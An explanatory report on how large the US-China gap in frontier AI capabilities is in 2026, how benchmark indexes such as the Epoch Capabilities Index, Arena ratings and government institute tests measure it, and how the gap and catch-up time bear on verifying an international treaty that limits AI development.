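# The US-China gap in AI capabilities and its effect on treaty bargaining

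## What the gap is and why it matters to negotiators

The US–China gap in AI capabilities is the difference in ability between the best AI models built in each country. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap matters to negotiators because several researchers have proposed that Washington and Beijing agree to limit the most advanced AI before it becomes too dangerous to control. Under such an agreement, the two countries would slow down or stop from unequal positions. Negotiators on each side would need to know how large the gap is and how long it would last if one side cheated.

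### Models, compute and weights

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The definition is relative, so a model can lose this status without changing. Legislators tend to want a fixed test. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing on a state statute of that year, reports that California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

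A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion of them, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, such as coding or long chains of reasoning. *Inference* means running the finished model for its users.

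Training and running AI models takes *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, rather than to bigger training runs. The extra compute lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

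The same chips can do any of these jobs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. A country that gives up a training run therefore keeps the chips needed to carry it out, which is one reason inspection would be hard.

An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers. American frontier developers mostly keep their weights private, and China is a major source of open-weight models, so many published estimates of "the gap" compare open models with closed ones. This is a reasonable but rough proxy for comparing the two countries. Exceptions include Amazon's Ergo, which is American and open,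 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was Chinese and available only through its developer's interface.

### Who leads in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, judges the American frontier to be largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok and is still called xAI in many sources) also build their own models.

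AI development in China is spread across many companies. They include Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek (models of the same name), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo), as well as ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun and the food-delivery company Meituan. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model from any country in early December. When it came out in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no previous open-weight model had scored so highly relative to the frontier.

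The company with the best Chinese model may change from one season to the next, so the national gap is not a gap between two particular firms. The number of Chinese developers also complicates a treaty, because Beijing would have to bind a dozen or more fierce competitors, while a limit on American development could begin with three companies.

### Eight points, six months, twelve months

Reports on the gap often give a single number without specifying what it measures. They use three different quantities, which can differ a good deal for the same pair of developers.

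Suppose developer A's best model scores 160 on a test and developer B's best scores 152. The *capability gap*, the difference in ability at one moment, is 8 points. If A's models first reached 152 six months ago, B's *calendar lag*, the time since the leader first had the follower's current ability, is six months.

Suppose A stops work. B would then need 12 months to draw level, and this period is called its *catch-up time*. B has been improving by about 1.3 points a month, the same pace as A, and would draw level in six months if it kept that pace. It would slow down because it has made most of its progress through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from leader to follower by any route. B reads A's papers, hires A's staff and practises *distillation*, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. As B approaches A, it has less left to learn from A, so it closes five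 and a half points in the first six months and needs another six months for the rest.

The arithmetic for that last step comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed number of points each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. For B's six-month lag to become a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion must supply about four fifths of B's speed at the moment A stops. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months. In this model, if two followers have the same lag, the one that relies more on diffusion from the leader takes longer to catch up after the leader stops.

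Analysts can estimate a capability gap or a calendar lag from test scores, but not catch-up time, because no leading developer has paused while a rival caught up. Gan's figures of six and 12 months are scenario inputs, not measurements of China. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI.

A gap in points does not correspond to a fixed number of months, because the lag also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on its own index, or four months. If the closed models had improved at two-thirds the speed, the same 8 points would have been a six-month lag.

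Calendar lag can grow even when no model changes. Raschka measures it by counting the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed, and it would have done so even if no laboratory had released anything in between.

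### What a treaty could limit

A *binding limit* is a restriction on AI development that a state accepts as an obligation to another state. It could cap compute, such as the number of advanced chips or the size of data centres, or cap the number of operations any one training run may use. It could also ban certain capabilities, such as the ability to do AI research without people, or restrict deployment, meaning who may release or use a model and whether anyone may publish its weights.

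A limit on capabilities most directly addresses what governments fear, but someone has to build and test a model to learn whether it exceeds the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a capability limit as preferable but settles for limiting compute as "an available proxy".

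Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than 100 times the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, but a factor of 100 leaves plenty of room for error. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep raising what developers can do under it. Developers could also get around a ceiling that covers only new models by post-training existing ones. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way from Kimi K3, which it had released in July. The model treaty accordingly restricts further training of existing models as well.

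Limits on deployment can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but the developer or its government can still use it. A rival would therefore have little reason to think the capability gap had shrunk.

*Verification* is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Methods range from counting chips to auditing data centres. Verification is meant to catch a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance that breaches the agreement, while the other party can still respond. The *response window* is the time the compliant party has to act before it loses its position.

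Catch-up time matters more here than the 8-point gap. Suppose A and B both agree to pause, but B secretly continues. A has at most 12 months before B draws level. If inspectors need seven months to find the hidden programme and A needs two more to restart its own, A resumes with about one point of its lead left. If the catch-up time were 10 months, A would have almost no lead left.

B, the follower, worries that A will cheat and extend its lead. How long B has to respond depends on how large a lead A would need before it could impose its will. Gan has to assume a figure for that lead, because it can't be derived from the time B would need to catch up. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree on the exact size of the gap and still want different things from the inspectors.

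### Why promises are not enough

The usual model of the underlying problem is the prisoners' dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they needed to be. In the AI version, each government chooses whether to restrain its developers or let them advance.

If the United States and China both hold back on AI development, they face less risk of catastrophe and save money, and neither loses ground to the other. If both race, they pay the full cost of development and face the full danger, and the outcome is still uncertain. If only the United States advances, it gains a commanding position and China gets its worst possible result. The positions are reversed if only China advances.

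Each government would then most prefer to advance while its rival holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while its rival advances. Each therefore does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without some outside check both race, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

Verification in an agreement is meant to make advancing alone less attractive, by making it likely that the other side will notice in time and restart its own development. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, describes the proposal as an arms control deal of this sort, in which joint regulation would let both countries take their time over safety without fear that the other was racing ahead. A bargain can still fail because one side will later have the power and the motive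 to break it, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*.

All this depends on the ranking, which is an assumption about what governments want. A government that sees little danger in AI, or expects to win, may prefer the race to mutual restraint, and then no bargain is possible. A government that thinks a two-sided race would almost certainly end in disaster might prefer to lose rather than join one. Gan points out that such a government's threat to restart after a breakout would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the other side.

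### Two questions for the evidence

Recent assessments differ on whether the gap is closing. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed". Seven months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile", a description consistent with the gap either widening or narrowing.

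The other question is whether a smaller gap, or *parity*, where neither side has a lead it could use, makes a treaty easier or harder. Finke expects the signatories' incentives to depend sensitively on how far the leading state is ahead of the next. The size of the lead may also affect what kind of treaty they consider. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has a very large lead. About 80 per cent of the world's AI chips are there, as is a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree that inspectors will chiefly monitor the United States, perhaps with economic benefits for China in return.

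One view is that a smaller gap helps negotiations, because a country far ahead sees little reason to stop and a country far behind will not sign away its chance to catch up. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would therefore have companies in several countries reach comparable capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.

The opposite view is that a smaller gap makes a treaty harder to reach, because a country that leads by only a few weeks can't safely pause to wait for inspectors' findings, as it could with a year's lead. Gan finds that nearly equal rivals have less time to respond to a secret advance, so they need more monitoring to deter one and may conclude that an agreement's burdens outweigh its benefits.

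## Public benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with a point for each program that works. Most models score close to zero on a hard benchmark when it is new, and a year or two later the best models all score close to 100 per cent, so a single benchmark can track AI progress only between those points. To estimate how many months China trails the United States, an analyst has to combine many benchmarks into one scale, add the models' release dates and decide what counts as catching up. Each of these choices can change the answer by months.

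### Joining many tests into one scale

The seven-month average for China comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many models have been tested on only some of the 41, so a plain average would give higher scores to those tested on easier benchmarks. School examiners use a method called item response theory to compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat both exams, their results show which was harder, and examiners can adjust the other pupils' marks accordingly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research paper behind the index, applies much the same method to models and benchmarks.

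Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast scores climb around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

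Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. It does not use release dates, nationality or compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, though these numbers are arbitrary. According to Epoch, a score means nothing alone, but a 10-point step should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

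The estimates are not very precise. In spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3.

### Reading off a lag

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point count as equal. The time since that day is China's lag, which has ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month figure dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

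The scores behind this series end in December 2025, when the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, had been more than a point above that since April 16, so the lag on December 15 was eight months. The capability gap that day was 8.7 points, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in, and this can change the lag considerably. In a later edition, the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, rose from 144.6 to 146.5, while o3's rose only from 146.8 to 147.3. This put the two models within a point of each other, which counts as a match under Epoch's rule. The first clearly better American model was then GPT-5, released on August 7, so the revised scores reduce the lag on December 15 from eight months to a little over four.

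No model had changed, and the revision was less than two points, but it had a large effect because the frontier advances in steps. A follower just below the height of a step is months further behind than one just above it. The lag measured on a single day is therefore weak evidence, and an average over many days is better.

### Why 8 points can be four months or seven

Epoch AI's two averages for open-weight models between January 1 and May 28, 2026, four months and 8 points, seem inconsistent. The best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, so 8 points should take 6.9 months. For 8 points to take only four months, the best score would have to rise by 24 points a year.

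Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines catching up. It resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If an open model beat a closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This test is generous because an open model can pass it even when it is probably worse than the closed one. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

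The remaining month is not surprising, because progress is uneven, and a new leading American model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag grows only as time passes. On April 22, 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring American model. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag was about five months on both days, because it is measured from November 18, 2025, when an American model, Gemini 3 Pro, first exceeded Kimi K2.6's score.

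Epoch AI's open-versus-closed study put the gap at four months for early 2026, slightly more than in an earlier edition, in which Epoch found three months and about 7 points for the period up to October 2025. These two editions are more comparable with each other than with Epoch's seven-month result for 2023–2025. That result uses different rules, years and models, so the difference between seven months and four does not establish a trend.

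### Arena and Stanford's 2.7 per cent

Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If one model's rating exceeds another's by d points, the chance that a voter prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an even chance, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

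Stanford's claim that the gap has "effectively closed" rests on these ratings. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, gives March 2026 scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. With d = 39, the formula gives 0.556, so voters should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time, a small but real lead.

The figure of 2.7 per cent is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464, and it is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap between the same two models would become 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would become 8.4 per cent, but voters would still prefer Claude 56 times in 100.

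The narrowing is real. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to winning 85 per cent of comparisons, so a fall to 56 per cent is a large change in users' preferences.

The 39-point gap amounts to six or seven months of progress at the pace of the best American rating, which rose by roughly 200 points in the 34 months to March 2026, or about 6 points a month. The conversion is rough because Arena's voters, their requests and the pool of competing models have all changed since 2023. But it suggests that "effectively closed" and "seven months behind" could describe the same two models. Both models also handle many user requests well, and votes on those requests pull the ratings together.

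Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put China's shortfall on leading benchmarks at 6 per cent in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Its figure for May was 9 per cent, and the average over the previous year was 10 to 15 per cent. The June figure predates Kimi K3.

Unlike an Elo rating, a percentage of tasks completed has a real zero. Its weakness is that the gap between two models' scores shrinks as a benchmark becomes easy, or *saturates*. By Epoch's formula, a model with an ECI score of 142 should score 33 per cent on ARC-AGI and one with 150 should score 72 per cent, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Once both have improved by 20 ECI points, they should score 97.0 and 99.4 per cent, a difference of 2.4 percentage points, although the follower is still 8 ECI points behind.

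Saturation could explain much of a decline over a year or more, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 9 to 6 per cent in a single month. Bloomberg's analysts attributed that fall to new models, especially Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming work that a model carries out over many steps).

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach to the public with o1-preview on September 12, 2024, 130 days earlier, which is the same lag Raschka gives for R1. DeepSeek had released its previous flagship, V3, only in December 2024. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 almost 10 months behind, though on a different index.

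Investors had not expected a Chinese company to follow so quickly. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. In February, R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena. In April, OpenAI released o3, and by Epoch's original scores no Chinese model passed it for the rest of the year.

An earlier, slower cycle also showed that a follower can match the leader on last year's tests just as the leader starts on a new set. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared open and closed models on each period's benchmarks, with the best result set at 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5, but OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models three months earlier.

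Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026, drew a stronger reaction still. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the commanding American lead "gone" and noted that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that it was six to 12 months. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the gap could narrow to "weeks". Axios' release-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), was more careful, noting that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

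Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged Moonshot's model the closest that open weights had come to the frontier since R1. It said R1 came close because DeepSeek was unusually quick to adopt a new method, while Kimi K3 did so because Moonshot carried out familiar methods well on a larger scale. If so, Kimi K3 is better evidence than R1 of what Chinese developers can do repeatedly.

Estimates of how far behind it was varied widely. Within days of the launch, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* One was ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5. The other was the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This index averages results from a handful of benchmarks, with weights chosen by the company's staff. Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis'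 *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate, like ECI.

| Measure | Nearest American models | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | GPT-5.5 | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
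| FrontierMath, hard mathematics (scaling01) | still behind GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because Raschka counts from the public release of the weights, which Moonshot had scheduled for July 27, while scaling01 counts from the launch. Counting from the launch would take 11 days off Raschka's figure. The rest of the spread comes from differences in what the indexes measure.

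Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on October 23. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. The lag was therefore 52 days when Moonshot put the model online and 64 days when it published the weights. By December 3, the lag had reached about three months, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

scaling01 also asked how long Chinese developers would take to reach a fixed American score. The target was 161, an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced to selected users on April 7, 2026. On its own trend Moonshot would get there on December 23, eight and a half months after Anthropic, and the trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. Moonshot may have arrived early. scaling01 puts Claude Fable 5 at 160, nearly the same level, and on the Progress Index Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5's successor by October. But Kimi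 K3 had also looked better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on ECI, so the early arrival may be more of the same disagreement.

These forecasts all assume that Chinese developers will keep up the pace they set while American models were still advancing, so none of them gives a catch-up time.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tasks affects benchmark results more than anything else. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. The Intelligence Index also gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. Customers pay for this kind of work, and Chinese models are very good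 at it. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites.

Dangerous capabilities would matter more for a treaty, and the gap in those looks wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Negotiators who relied on the Kimi K3 headlines would have been judging the gap mostly by tests of office work and programming.

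A second possibility is that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to 10 months on the private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so with private ones. The study has only about 110 data points, and the public and private tests may also cover different subjects. Still, a difference of about four months is as large as some estimates of the entire gap.

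Tuning to benchmarks probably inflates Chinese models' scores somewhat, but it can't explain all of Kimi K3's results. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a private test of long office assignments that Moonshot had not seen. However, Kimi K3 did badly on FrontierMath, whose problems are also mostly unpublished.

Some of the disagreement comes from how models are measured. Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its Intelligence Index as models master them. On that index, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version, scored 55 in October. Willison recorded the October result, which was three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* later listed K3.1 Pro at 46, and by early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S.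 Model Level* (2026). Since the model's parameters are fixed, the nine-point drop must come from the measurement. The Intelligence Index is useful for comparing models on one day but is a poor basis for a trend, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index.

The indexes also don't account for the money, time or compute a model needs to reach its score. Developers can often raise a model's score by letting it work longer, and Artificial Analysis plots the highest-scoring setting. Kimi K3 is cheaper per task on the Intelligence Index, at $0.94, than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it took about two and a half times as long per task as Claude Fable 5 on the private office test. Price is also an imperfect guide to the compute a model uses, because profit margins vary. scaling01 thinks lags on ECI understate the American lead because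 the index doesn't account for the resources behind a score. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies would still be ahead.

Some estimates use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. In 2024 this was a bad approximation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July, whereas Epoch had measured a Chinese lag of 14 months in May. This helps explain why Epoch found a three-month lag for open models and a seven-month lag for China over nearly the same years. By 2026 the approximation was much better. On April 20 Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max through its own servers, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch scored them at 150.2 and 151.6 respectively. Still, the best Chinese system need not be open, as ByteDance's model on Arena shows.

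These measures cover only publicly available models. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the gap between laboratories may be larger than leaderboards show.

### Narrowing, steady or cyclical

The lag grows every day between strong Chinese releases and shrinks when one comes out. On November 3, 2026, the day before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 194 days had passed since a US model first reached Kimi K3's level. The actual lag was probably shorter, because Xiaomi and DeepSeek had released models in the meantime. A day later, the lag was 64 days. Journalists write about the gap mostly when a new model comes out, so their coverage usually describes the lag when it is shortest.

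Apart from the cycle, the Chinese lag has fallen well below the 14 months that Epoch measured in May 2024. For open-weight models as a group, however, Raschka's count shows the lag at release rising from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 130 days for R1 in January 2025. The trend since then depends on the index. Raschka's figures fall to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looks like steady narrowing. On ECI, the stricter version of Epoch's test gave a lag of six months for early 2026, and scaling01's trend lines gave 6.1 months in July. Both are only slightly below the seven-month average for 2023–2025, which includes the very long lags of the early period. When Haselhorst redrew a popular chart of the open-model lag using ECI instead of the Intelligence Index, the recent collapse in the lag did not appear.

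The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers really are catching up in agentic coding and office work, which dominate the Artificial Analysis indexes, but remain about as far behind as before in mathematics, cybersecurity and the other abilities that ECI or separate tests measure. For general capability in late 2026, a lag of three to six months fits the public evidence better than parity or a lag of a year.

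Extending the trends further gives contradictory results. In scaling01's projections from July 2026, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never do on ECI.

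## Tests by American and British government institutes

Public leaderboards mostly test AI models in the form that customers get, often on questions that developers could have seen. Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can avoid both problems. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In 2026, they estimated that leading Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the American frontier, depending on the model and the tasks.

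CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published all the evaluations below under its earlier name.

### What the institutes can test

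American developers put filters on their public models to block dangerous requests, so a test of a public model's hacking ability partly measures the filters. CAISI says in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off. Negotiators would want a comparison without filters, because a government that used its own country's models for hacking would probably turn the filters off.

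CAISI also writes tests that it keeps private. In one, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI checks the result against hidden test cases. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses, in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

When a Chinese model is open-weight, CAISI downloads it and runs it on its own servers. It repeats one or two of the developer's published tests to check that it has configured the model properly. The institutes have less freedom before a developer publishes the weights, and they can't test a Chinese model that its developer keeps secret. They also can't test everything. In December 2026 the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's publications was GLM-5.3, from August, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was missing.

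### A scale where 400 points means ten times the odds

CAISI combines its test results with the simplest form of item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. Unlike Epoch, CAISI estimates a difficulty, δ, for each individual task and uses the same slope for all of them. For a model with capability θ, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI scales capability scores so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10 and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about three.

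In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should have odds of solving any task that are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's should be 14 to 1, a success rate of 93 per cent. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 per cent of the time, and on an easier one that DeepSeek's model solves 90 per cent of the time, 99 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, DeepSeek's model would average 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 85 per cent.

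Each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of success are between 11 and 18 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of tests matters more than the margin of error. The formula assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage on every task, but the two models tied at 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, while on a set of hacking exercises GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 per cent. The 460-point gap is an average over very different subjects, so it would change if they were weighted differently.

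### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 40.0. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 per cent and V3.1 scored 89.0.

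In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in four areas. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The published scores are somewhat better than that judgment suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, it scored 50.5 per cent to V3.1's 36.7. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament it scored 93.1 per cent, the highest of the seven models in the table, which included GPT-5.

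In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months.

| Benchmark | Area | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
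| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

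DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was far behind on only three. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the huge difference in overall scores to these three and criticize each of them. They object that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and extrapolated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

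CAISI's weights make the three benchmarks count for even more. It weights the five areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three make up half the total score, because hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, worth a fifth of the score, and PortBench is worth a tenth.

CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. It also scored the American models on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, so the unusual method should not favour either side much. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench also deserve weight because their questions are not public. Still, the eight-month figure depends heavily on a few tests, and an index mostly of mathematics would show hardly any gap.

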